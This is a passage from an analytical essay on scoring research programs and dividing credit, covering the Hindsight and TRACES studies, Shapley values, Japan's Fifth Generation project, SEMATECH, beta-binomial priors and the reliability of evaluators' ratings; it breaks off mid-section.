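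The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. An improved torpedo relies on the same physics as the old one, and Hindsight's teams counted only what was new. They traced fewer than 16% of the technology events to science done after 1935. The others came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Every radar depends on Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, but they were too old to count as an event. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this and suggested that undirected science becomes useful largely through what engineers learn as undergraduates.

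TRACES had the opposite bias, toward basic science. It studied wholly new products, which are likely to be closer to basic science than improved ones, and it stopped at each product's first introduction, before most of the engineering that usually follows. In Hindsight's data, 41% of the events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II took place after development started.

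Hindsight and TRACES also used different categories. Hindsight's teams classed the development of a new material as technology, while a TRACES team could class it as non-mission research if the inventor had no particular use in mind. Each TRACES team made these decisions for the innovation it studied.

Each sponsor got an answer that suited it. The Defense Department asked which research had improved its weapons, and found that it had directly funded 85% of the events while paying for only an estimated 55% to 65% of the relevant research nationwide. NSF needed to show that research with no stated use eventually proves useful. Politics also affected the wording of Hindsight's first report. A draft described the contribution of recent undirected science as very small. After NSF and the White House science office raised concerns, the Defense Department replaced this with a milder statement that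 recent science had contributed most when it was directed at a need.

Hindsight's later defenders argue that its window of about 20 years was long enough, because events in its timelines become rarer the further one looks back beyond about five years before a system's development. If the window had cut off a large part of the history, there should be many events close to the cutoff. This is a good argument for improvements to mature weapons but a much weaker one for basic science, because technology makes up 91% of the events and so determines the shape of the timelines. Hindsight's own data also show that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A 20-year window would miss much of that research. The defenders argue more convincingly that the two studies examined different kinds of innovation and may both be roughly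 right.

Neither study can supply a base rate, because both began with successes. TRACES's 70% would be the same whether one non-mission project in ten had led to something useful or one in ten thousand. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, writes that research sponsors prefer to work backwards from a success because the data are easier to get and because they have little interest in research that may not have led to anything. He called for agencies to track research forward from the original grants, although he accepted that such a system would miss most informal exchanges of ideas.

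Counting events is also a poor way to measure how much each one contributed. Hindsight's final report gave every event in a weapon equal weight. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering justified this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still bulky and unreliable. A critic who worked at NSF later objected that equal weights treated the transistor as no more important than minor advances. The project had also set out to measure the return on each piece of research but never found a way. One difficulty was that the advances worked in combination, so a weapon's overall improvement was not simply the sum of separate improvements.

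### Why counterfactual impacts don't add up

When contributors depend on each other, their counterfactual impacts (the difference each one made) don't add up to the total impact, so they can't be used to divide the credit.

Effective altruists have discussed an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can together fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit. If either withdraws, the project fails and the benefit is lost, so each of them makes a difference of 15 units. Their impacts add up to 30 units, twice the benefit the project produces.

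Suppose two research programs are working on a result worth 15, and either would reach it alone. If one closed, the other would still deliver the result, so each has an impact of zero. Their impacts add up to zero, although the world would lose all 15 if both closed. Simultaneous discoveries, such as that of calculus, follow this pattern.

A forecaster who credits each laboratory with its full counterfactual impact can miscount the successes in a reference class. If ten laboratories were all essential to one vaccine, the forecaster will record ten vaccines. If two laboratories duplicated each other's work, the forecaster will record none.

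### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint total among contributors. In his method, the contributors hypothetically join one at a time, and each gets credit for the value it adds. The result depends on the order, so the calculation is repeated for every possible order. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it adds.

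Let *n* be the number of contributors and *v*(*S*) the value that a group *S* would produce by itself. The Shapley value of contributor *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and *s* is the number of members in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1.

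With two contributors, there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| | Both needed | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the first to join | 0 | 15 |
| Added by the second to join | 15 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ × 0 + ½ × 15 = 7.5 | ½ × 15 + ½ × 0 = 7.5 |
| Counterfactual impact of each | 15 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 15 in both cases, as they should.

Contributors can also get unequal shares. Suppose one program owns the only suitable dataset for a problem, any of three laboratories could use it to find the answer, and the answer is worth 120. The dataset adds 120 unless it comes first in the order, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, so its owner gets 90. Each laboratory gets 10. The owner would get 120 and the laboratories nothing if credit were assigned by counterfactual impact.

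### Arguments for the Shapley value

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, contributors who play identical roles get identical shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. Finally, dividing the credit for two results separately and then adding each contributor's shares gives the same answer as dividing the combined total.

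The Shapley value also removes any advantage from joining last. If Alice pays after Bob, she can claim credit for all 15 units of benefit, because the half-funded project was worthless without her $1,000. Bob could claim the same if he paid last. The Shapley value credits each of them with 7.5 units, whoever pays first.

Blame raises the same problem. Suppose ten people each reproduce GPT-2, an early text-generating AI model, and put it online, and all the harm follows from the first release. Each can truthfully say the harm would have happened without them. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of the harm, which seems much closer to most people's judgment than holding nobody responsible.

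Supporters also recommend using the Shapley value to decide what to fund. Suppose Alice and Bob could instead pay for two separate $1,000 projects, each worth 10. The joint project gives each of them a counterfactual impact of 15, so each may prefer it, although the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones, so choosing by Shapley value would lead them to the better plan.

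### Arguments against it

The Shapley value depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose an Indian state spends $60 million on clinics and vaccinates 3 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the number rises to 3.5 million. If the state government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, or $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, or $2.20 each. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations in both cases.

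If credit is split equally among essential contributors, each one's share depends on how far back we look for contributors, and the formula doesn't determine that. A program that was one of ten essential contributors to an innovation would get a tenth of the credit, but only a hundredth if a historian with a longer time window added ninety essential discoveries from earlier decades. The disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES was partly about how far back to look.

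The Shapley value can also reward redundant work. Suppose one program is already certain to reach a goal worth 15, and a second program must choose between duplicating it and taking on a different problem worth 5. If the second program duplicates the first, its Shapley value is 7.5. If it takes on the other problem, its Shapley value is 5, but the world gets 20 instead of 15. A funder who maximized Shapley value would pay for the duplicate, while one who maximized counterfactual impact would compare 0 with 5 and fund work on the other problem. This is a serious problem for the supporters' claim that people who each maximize their own Shapley value per dollar will together achieve the most good.

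Even in the example with Alice and Bob, the Shapley value is a good guide only if both can still change their minds. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, Alice can complete it and produce 15, or leave it unfinished and produce 10 elsewhere. Her Shapley value is higher if she leaves (10 against 7.5), but the world is worse off. Alice should base her decision on the difference her money makes given what Bob has done, which her fair share of the credit doesn't measure.

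This is the strongest objection, as the table above shows. An indispensable partner and a redundant one both have a Shapley value of 7.5, although the total would fall by 15 without the first and stay the same without the second. Anyone deciding whether to fund a program needs to know whether it is indispensable or redundant.

Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of information. Estimating one program's counterfactual impact requires imagining one alternative history, which is already difficult. For the Shapley values of ten programs, a forecaster needs the value that each of 1,024 possible groups would have produced. If every contributor was essential, they all get equal shares, but real programs rarely fit such a simple pattern.

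### A range instead of a single share

A more recent paper, *Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025), challenges the idea that there is one correct division. It examines how much each of two successive causes contributed to their combined effect. Some of the effect comes from one cause alone. The rest is joint, either because the causes strengthen or weaken each other or because the first helped bring about the second.

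Weitze proposes four properties that a causal division should have, such as giving no credit to a cause that could not have affected the outcome. He proves that a division has all four properties only if it gives each cause its individual effect plus some share of the joint effect, and that any split of the joint effect satisfies them. The Shapley value is therefore one acceptable division among many. The result rules out some popular methods, including the marketing practice of crediting a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer saw.

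He recommends reporting the smallest and largest amounts of credit that a cause could receive. In the vaccination example, the state would have reached 3 million people by itself and the charity none. Together they reached 3.5 million, so the joint effect is 500,000. The state's credit lies between 3 million and 3.5 million, and the charity's between zero and 500,000. The state's share is therefore at least 86% on any acceptable division. The charity's Shapley value of 250,000 is just the midpoint of its range.

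For Alice and Bob, the whole benefit is joint, so each can receive anything from 0 to 15. The range is also 0 to 15 when either of two programs would have been enough on its own. Weitze finds the ambiguity even when every alternative history is known, so more data would not narrow these ranges. When he applied the method to two existing experiments, the range was wide for one on how the framing of a message affects people and narrow for one on early-childhood programs.

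If a failed program's early results persuade a second team to try, and that team succeeds, the first team can claim credit for starting the chain and the second for finishing it. Weitze treats both claims as reasonable. Such effects are difficult to measure, because an experiment that assigned both programs at random would remove the first program's influence on whether the second one happens.

His result covers only two causes and takes the list of causes as given, so it does not settle how far back to trace an innovation. It also does not show that the Shapley value is a bad way to share a prize. Treating equal contributors equally is a principle of fairness, and people may reasonably want it even where the causal facts allow other divisions.

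### When credit needs to be divided

The first of the three questions that a forecaster can answer with a success rate is whether a goal will be reached, and answering it doesn't require dividing credit. If five programs jointly developed a vaccine by the deadline, the goal was reached once, however they split the work.

A funder considering one more program needs to know the program's counterfactual impact, given what others have already committed to do. If several funders can still coordinate, they should compare the total benefit of each possible plan. Alice and Bob can see that a total of 20 is more than 15 without calculating anyone's share. Weitze similarly advises optimizing decisions directly where possible and using attribution mainly to explain results to other people.

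Rewarding past contributors requires a sharing rule, because a foundation with a $1 million prize can't pay $1 million to each of ten essential laboratories. The Shapley value is a sensible default if everyone agrees on who contributed and what each group could have done without the others. The foundation should announce the rule and the unit of counting, such as laboratories or whole universities, before the work begins. Otherwise, each laboratory will be able to see from the result which rule would pay it most. The foundation should also decide in advance whether to pay for duplicate work, since under the Shapley value two laboratories would each get half the prize even if either could have done everything alone.

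## How do two well-documented programs score under different rules?

Two computing programs of the 1980s are documented well enough to test these rules. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project has a reputation as a failure, although several researchers who evaluated it called it a success. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, set out to rescue their industry, which recovered, but possibly for other reasons.

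### What Japan promised

In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a nonprofit, set up a committee at the request of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to decide what kind of computers the country would need in the 1990s. The committee presented its plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and JIPDEC (1982) published an English summary the following March.

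The summary describes computers whose intelligence would "approach that of a human being". People would talk to them in everyday language and show them pictures. The computers would learn, draw inferences and help write their own software. The planned applications included translation, question answering and speech understanding. JIPDEC expected these machines to be widely used in the 1990s, and to help Japan save energy and care for its ageing population.

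Some of these promises were too broad to score. At the 1981 conference, C. Read, who ran a research organisation for the major British banks, asked for clear, specific social objectives instead of "motherhood" statements that nobody could disagree with.

The project also had a much narrower technical target. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) quotes an article in which Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who worked on the project, described it. The team planned to spend ten years building a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences, or steps of reasoning, a second. The software would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

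A machine could hit this target without understanding speech, so the score depends largely on which of the two goals is used. Furukawa's article is weaker evidence of the original goal than a document from 1982 would be, because he wrote it after most of the research had ended. Still, a numerical target is harder to redefine afterwards than a general purpose.

### What the project built

MITI paid for the whole project, which ran for eleven years instead of ten at a new institute called ICOT. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that it cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

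The engineers started with Prolog, an existing logic programming language, and built a workstation and an operating system around an extended version of it. They then found that Prolog had no good way to run many operations at once, which a machine with a thousand processors needs to do. One of them, Kazunori Ueda, designed GHC, a new language that could do this well. The team built parallel computers to run a language based on GHC, wrote an operating system for them, and tested the result on problems such as chip design, theorem proving and legal reasoning.

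The project probably came close to its speed target. Furukawa forecast that by 2000 a single circuit board would make 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as a board in the project's final machines. That implies about 200,000 a second for each of the project's boards, which held one processor. A thousand boards would make 200 million, within the target range, if dividing up the work didn't slow them down.

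None of this produced a computer that people could talk to. Kahaner also quotes JIPDEC's own Yuji Yamadori, who said the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

### The verdicts of 1992

The New York Times judged the project much more harshly. Its story of 5 June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper explained that the industry had changed direction during the decade while the project had not. By then MITI was offering the software free to anyone who would take it, including foreigners.

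In the same month, foreign researchers gave their own evaluations at a workshop. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro revisited his 1982 report on the project, in which he had named two goals: to develop integrated hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next decade, and to raise Japan's prestige through original research that other countries could use. Shapiro (1992) judged both "fully achieved".

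He also wrote that believers in the approach, himself included, had expected logic programming to prove its superiority beyond doubt within ten years, and commercial applications to be well on their way. Neither had happened. He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed its applications in "an artificial setup" instead of leaving them to people who needed them. The French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions had warned of this at the 1981 conference, saying that the planners did not seem to have consulted users enough.

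Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, also called the project a "major success", but based this judgment on its wider influence. He conceded that some speech-processing forecasts had been too ambitious. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the technical work for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

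These evaluators were not neutral. Treleaven and Tick had both worked at ICOT. Shapiro had designed one of the languages that inspired GHC, and he joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had used the workshop to press MITI officials to keep the institute open. But the evaluators knew the software far better than a newspaper reporter could. They did not dispute that industry had made little use of it, and disagreed with the newspaper mainly about whether that mattered.

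### Was competitiveness a goal?

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it did not matter, because improving Japan's industrial competitiveness was "never the goal". They say the project's main purpose was to do basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it succeeded. Furukawa similarly recalled that the planners had wanted national computer projects to shift from competitiveness towards scientific contributions to the world.

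Documents from the time do not support the claim that competitiveness was never a goal. JIPDEC listed meeting international competition among the roles of the new computers. It expected the project to help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and to give the country bargaining power. It is quite plausible, though, that competitiveness was not the main goal. JIPDEC paired competition with international cooperation and wrote that Japan should stop chasing more developed countries and begin to lead in research. Shapiro's 1982 report also emphasised prestige and shared results, not sales.

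The project also scores poorly under the weaker claim. Without competitiveness, the 1982 plan's goals still include computers that understand speech, translate languages and approach human intelligence, and the project did not deliver them. Computers now converse and translate speech using neural networks. A forecaster who counts goals instead of programs would therefore record a success, but one that came decades late and by a different method from the project's.

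The most reasonable score on the original goal is failure, because the 1982 summary is the best record of what the planners told the public before work began. A forecaster who used the technical target would probably record a success. The split rating can't determine which score is right, because it requires the date on which the goal changed, and nobody recorded one. Nakamura and Shibuya describe a purpose that was in the plan from the start, but they present it as almost the whole plan, which looks more like redescribing the goal than revising it.

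### By-products of the Fifth Generation

Supporters often credit the project with advancing logic programming. The planners had chosen logic programming as their method, so this was not strictly a by-product. It is also unclear how much of the progress depended on the project. GHC took its central idea from two earlier languages, one by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and one by Shapiro, so someone would probably have designed a similar language before long. A complete computer system built on such a language was much less likely to appear elsewhere. But Shapiro warned that the software would not survive without continued support from ICOT, partly because it ran only on the project's own machines.

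The New York Times also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Ishikawa's figure of around 100 counts only those the project employed, so both could be right. If training had been the only benefit, the project would have cost about $4 million per engineer if it trained 100, or about $400,000 if it trained 1,000. Japanese companies would surely have trained some of them anyway.

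The largest claimed by-product is a change in how other countries organised research. Before 1981, Treleaven wrote, European companies and universities had very little contact with each other, even within one country. Government delegations came home from the Tokyo conference convinced that Japan had a better system. The European Commission then set up a joint research program called ESPRIT, and Britain set up another called Alvey. Gaines supports part of this story in an early account, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, describing the Japanese proposal as a shock and saying that Western research quickly reoriented to match it. American companies also formed a research consortium in response, according to the New York Times, and the Defense Department began a large program on intelligent machines partly for the same reason.

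Treleaven similarly thought the launch had pushed companies in Japan to move major resources into software. In all these cases, the effect came mostly from the announcement. Governments and companies reacted to Japan's stated plans years before ICOT had results, and they would have reacted in much the same way if the research had produced nothing. A funder can't expect this effect from an ordinary program whose launch doesn't alarm anyone.

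Europe and America might have moved to joint research without the Fifth Generation, because they already had another Japanese example to copy: the government-backed projects on which Japan's chip makers worked together in the late 1970s. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) says that Americans believed these projects had greatly improved Japanese chip-making, and that this belief helped shape SEMATECH. The Fifth Generation therefore probably only sped up the move to joint research elsewhere, and nobody has measured by how much. The best evidence would be European planning papers from before October 1981. If they already proposed joint programs, the project deserves much less credit.

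### How SEMATECH changed its plan

Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985. Two years later, fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. GAO, the auditor that had trouble counting DARPA's successes, reviewed SEMATECH's progress for Congress.

According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), SEMATECH's original mission was to enable the American industry to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. The plan had three phases, each based on the width of the lines in a chip's circuits. The widths listed in GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) are 0.8 microns, the existing standard, then 0.5 microns, at which the United States would draw level with Japan, and finally 0.35 microns, at which it would take the lead.

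At first, the members planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium, mainly on a factory for jointly developing and demonstrating manufacturing methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their own advanced factories from American suppliers. Purchases that low threatened the suppliers' survival, so SEMATECH shifted money to them. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. It gave up work on testing and packaging chips, and a year later its factory was running at only about 60% of capacity.

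The change looks much more like learning than rescue. SEMATECH made it openly, in response to a specific finding, and adopted a goal it was far from meeting. GAO criticized the timing, saying that a proper study of the suppliers at the start would have led to the same decision sooner. But three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had strayed from developing manufacturing processes into giving cash to equipment companies.

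SEMATECH kept its aim of restoring American leadership but greatly changed its plan for achieving it, so whether its goal changed depends on how broadly one states the goal. In April 1989 it also moved the deadline for its last phase from the end of 1992 to the middle of 1993, which its planners said would still be soon enough to overtake foreign competitors.

SEMATECH missed its original goal. In September 1992, GAO expected the American industry only to match Japan in equipment by the end of the year. It also expected Japanese manufacturers to still have lower costs, because a larger share of their chips worked. GAO concluded that the original mission was unrealistic for a five-year program of that size, although one member company defended ambitious goals as a way to motivate staff.

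SEMATECH did better on its newer goal of strengthening suppliers. It was on schedule to show by the end of 1992 that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. Executives at 23 of the 26 suppliers GAO interviewed said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved.

### The American recovery

The economists Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe the American chip industry's rebound against Japanese competitors after the mid-1980s and a rise in its profitability from 1988. The average return on sales rose from 24% before 1988 to 31% between 1988 and 1993 for SEMATECH's members, and from 16% to 19% for other American chip firms. The average return on assets barely changed for either group, so the size of the recovery depends on the measure.

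SEMATECH's timing is evidence against giving it most of the credit. According to GAO, the consortium installed its first manufacturing equipment in October 1988, so it could have done very little to raise profits that year. It could have contributed more to the industry's continued growth in the 1990s.

Irwin and Klenow think three other developments may together explain most of the turnaround. The dollar fell sharply around the time SEMATECH began, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan weakened foreign competition. The market also shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

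### The effect on members' research spending

All three changes affected members and non-members alike, so comparing the two groups might isolate SEMATECH's effect. Irwin and Klenow did this with data on 71 American firms, six of them members, from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for each firm's age, its usual level of research spending and industry-wide changes, they found that membership appeared to lower research spending as a share of sales by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of 1.4 points would be about $300 million a year at the members' 1991 sales.

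The members' average share rose after 1988, from 10.5% to 11.4%, but the non-members' share rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The $300 million is therefore an estimate of how much more the members would have spent without SEMATECH.

Lower research spending could be a good result. If several companies had been doing the same research separately, they could do it once, share the results and know as much as before for less money. Irwin and Klenow favoured this explanation over the idea that SEMATECH made its members pay for research that also helped their rivals, and that each member would otherwise have left to others. In that case spending should have risen. They argued that the saving did not justify a subsidy, since companies that can save money by sharing research have every reason to do so without one.

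Even if the estimate is right, the saving can't explain much of the recovery. Irwin and Klenow found that membership was associated with a rise of 5 to 7 percentage points in return on sales, relative to non-members. A saving of 1.4% of sales would account for about a quarter of that.

The estimate also has serious problems. When Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and repeated the analysis, they could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had switched two sets of figures in their main table. One published reduction of about 1 percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point, although a version that gave larger firms more weight still showed a reduction of 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but their results had wide margins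 of error and changed with the choice of firms and method.

They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this could not show whether the subsidy was worthwhile. Sharing the early stages of research can also raise spending, by making later projects cheap enough to be worth starting. And a subsidy may be justified even if rivals learn nothing from an invention, because the company that made it rarely captures its full value. Their argument is stronger than Irwin and Klenow's on both points.

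### Other evidence of SEMATECH's impact

Flamm and Wang give more weight to the fact that the members kept funding SEMATECH when the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that the companies found it useful, but it doesn't show that they would have founded it without public money, or that SEMATECH caused the recovery. Within a few years the consortium had also admitted foreign companies, so the members were no longer paying for a purely American revival.

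Executives at chip makers that had not joined SEMATECH had less reason to flatter the program, so their opinions are informative. GAO interviewed executives at ten of these companies. Most said their own companies had gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, but five of the ten thought it was improving the American industry's position to at least a moderate extent.

Investors seem to have expected the gains to go mainly to companies that used chips. A study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that made chips and built them into their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. An evaluator who looked only at chip makers' profits could therefore miss much of the benefit.

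SEMATECH also developed common methods for testing equipment. One member told GAO that the industry would not have adopted such shared standards if the companies had continued to act alone. These methods were close enough to the consortium's mission to count as part of the plan. SEMATECH also became a model for new research consortia in Japan in the mid-1990s. That was more clearly a by-product, since the program was meant to help American companies beat Japanese ones.

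SEMATECH probably helped American equipment suppliers and saved its members some money. The evidence that it caused much of the industry's recovery is weak.

### The scores compared

Both programs failed when judged by their original goals and deadlines. If a forecaster accepts basic research as the Fifth Generation's goal and stronger suppliers as SEMATECH's, both probably succeeded. A question mark in the table means the evidence doesn't settle the result.

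| Rule | Fifth Generation | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | Failed on the 1982 plan, though it probably met its technical target | Failed, because the industry had only drawn level in equipment by the end of 1992 |
| Revised goal | Passed as basic research, but this may be a redescription of the goal | Probably passed on stronger suppliers; ? on leadership by mid-1993 |
| Partial delivery | Some: a working parallel computer system, but no conversation or near-human intelligence | Most: equipment as good as Japan's, but higher costs per chip |
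| By-products | Many: trained engineers and a push towards joint research abroad | Few: mainly a model for research consortia in Japan |
| Counterfactual impact | ? It probably hastened joint research in Europe, by an unknown amount | ? The dollar, the trade agreement and microprocessors may explain most of the recovery |

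## How do scored outcomes become a prior probability?

The Fifth Generation and SEMATECH both missed their original goals, so their combined success rate is zero. That doesn't mean the next ambitious program is certain to fail, because two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Even with twenty cases, the share that succeeded would be only a rough guide to the next program's chance of success.

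### From a count to a probability

Suppose every program of a certain kind has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. A forecaster who knows nothing about such programs might start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is known as a uniform prior. Each success then makes high values of *p* more plausible, and each failure makes low values more plausible. After *s* successes in *n* programs, the average of the possible values, weighted by how plausible each has become, is

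(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession sets the next program's chance of success as if the forecaster had already seen two extra programs, one that succeeded and one that failed. After two failures in two programs, the rule gives the next program a 1/4 chance of success.

The average comes from a beta distribution. In Beta(*a*, *b*), the plausibility of each value of *p* is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, and the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The probability of a record with *s* successes and *n* − *s* failures is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The beta-binomial update multiplies the prior by this probability, which adds the exponents and gives Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*).

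Of the twenty ten-year programs in the foundation's reference class, four met their original goals. Suppose another five met only a revised goal, six delivered part of what they promised, and five delivered nothing. Suppose also that two of the four full successes would have happened anyway.

| What counts as success | Successes out of 20 | Raw rate | Prior for the next program |
|---|---|---|---|
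| Original goal, with a result that would not have come anyway | 2 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Original goal | 4 | 20% | 0.23 |
| Original or revised goal | 9 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Any delivery | 15 | 75% | 0.73 |

The update moves each raw rate towards one half by at most four percentage points. The choice of success rule affects the prior far more, since the highest prior is over five times the lowest.

Twenty programs also leave *p* quite uncertain under any one rule. For original goals the curve is Beta(5, 17), which gives *p* a 95% chance of being between 8% and 42%. The mean, 0.23, is enough to estimate the next program's chance of success. The width matters when new results arrive, because they shift a wide prior more than a narrow one. One more success would raise the mean from 0.23 to 0.26.

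The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each. It gives 0.21 for the original goals of the twenty programs, so the choice of prior hardly matters there. The choice matters more with only two programs, both failures, where the Jeffreys prior gives 0.17 and the uniform prior gives 0.25.

The counts don't have to be whole numbers. If the foundation thinks each of the four full successes had a 50% chance of happening anyway, the expected number that made a difference is two, and the mean is still 0.14. Programs with censored outcomes need separate treatment before they enter the count.

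### When the score is not a chance

A foundation might prefer one number that includes partial credit. It could award 1 point for meeting the original goal, 0.5 for meeting a revised goal, 0.25 for partial delivery and 0 for nothing. The twenty programs would then earn 4 + 2.5 + 1.5, or 8 points. Substituting 8 for *s* gives 9/22, or 0.41.

This is the expected score of the next program. The chance that the program will succeed in full is still 0.23, so a funder who confused the two would think full success almost twice as likely as it is. Twenty programs would also earn 8 points if eight succeeded completely and twelve failed completely, or if each earned 0.4. A funder who needs a working vaccine would much prefer the first record, because no program in the second finished one.

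An expected score is useful if the points reflect value. If a full success is worth $100 million and the other results are worth $50 million and $25 million, the next program has an expected value of about $41 million. The weights need to be justified in money or some other measure of benefit, and that justification is seldom available for research.

### How reliable are the scores?

Scorers make mistakes, and the people who run a program tend to err in its favor. The World Bank has unusually good data on this because its Independent Evaluation Group checks the staff's own ratings. In a 2016 review of this system, the group reported that it had lowered the ratings of 34% of projects in fiscal years 2012 to 2014.

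Weak or missing evidence contributed to 70% of downgrades in a random sample of 105, so a low rating can mean poor results, poor records or both. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group noted that many people who use the ratings seem unaware of this. A forecaster who counts every low rating as a failure will set the base rate of success too low for programs that kept bad records.

Staff are even more optimistic while a project is still running. In research by Patricia Geli and others that the review cites, staff ratings from the first quarter of a project's life identified only 3% of the projects that ended with unsatisfactory ratings, and ratings from the second quarter identified 17%. A simple statistical model using facts anyone could observe early on identified between 40% and 46%. A research team's confidence halfway through its program is probably no better evidence than these staff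 ratings, since research is harder to monitor than most lending projects.

Later figures show closer agreement between staff and evaluators. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* (2021) puts the "disconnect" between the two groups' outcome ratings at 18% of projects in fiscal year 2019 and 15% in fiscal year 2020. These figures may not measure quite the same thing as the 34%. Even if they do, agreement can rise without the ratings becoming more accurate. The 2016 review found that staff sometimes proposed a relatively low rating just to avoid a downgrade.

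The evaluators' independence also has limits. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), they checked 307 project reports that year from their desks, using evidence from each report and an interview with the project's last team leader. This can expose claims that a report's own evidence doesn't support, but is much less likely to expose false data.

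Early scores can mislead too. The 2021 report put 88% of the projects that closed in fiscal year 2020 in the satisfactory range, based on the 194 rated by then. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) covers 248 projects from the same year and puts the share at just over 83%. If the earlier ratings stayed the same, only about two-thirds of the projects rated later were in the satisfactory range. The evaluators have also found in other years that reports completed quickly tend to get higher ratings. A forecaster who collects recent research programs should expect the successful ones to publish their final reports first.

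### Grading vague predictions

World Bank projects at least have written targets. Vague goals are harder to score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's long list of predictions about 2009 and 2019, published in a 1999 book, is a good test of how much harder.

Kurzweil later counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 in another count. As an outside check, *Assessing Kurzweil* split his text into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order. The paper compared several sets of grades and concluded that he could not claim an accuracy above 50%. The harshest graders judged 30% of the statements true and 57% false. Graders consistently found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide.

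Some of this gap may come from how people divided the text into predictions, because a paragraph with one correct idea and three wrong ones can count as one prediction or four. But this is unlikely to explain a drop from 94% to 50% or less. Kurzweil knew what he had meant, so he could read a vague sentence in whatever way best fit what happened. The leaders of a research program are in the same position when they score their own goals.

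In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and judged about half of them plainly false. The volunteers agreed only moderately. The standard deviation of the grades for a single statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean that everyone agreed, 1.4 that the grades were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 that half the volunteers chose each extreme.

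The graders were unanimous on only five statements, and they graded all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes. They disagreed most about whether computing was everywhere, so that a student without a computer was rarely at a disadvantage. Almost anyone can check whether phones project images, but people interpret "everywhere" and "rarely" differently.

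A forecaster can reduce this kind of error by having several people score each program separately and averaging their scores, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. If all the scorers work in the program's field and want it to look successful, adding more of them makes the average look more certain without making it less biased.

### Correcting for scorers' mistakes

If a forecaster knows how often scorers are wrong, a short formula can correct the success rate. The formula uses four quantities:

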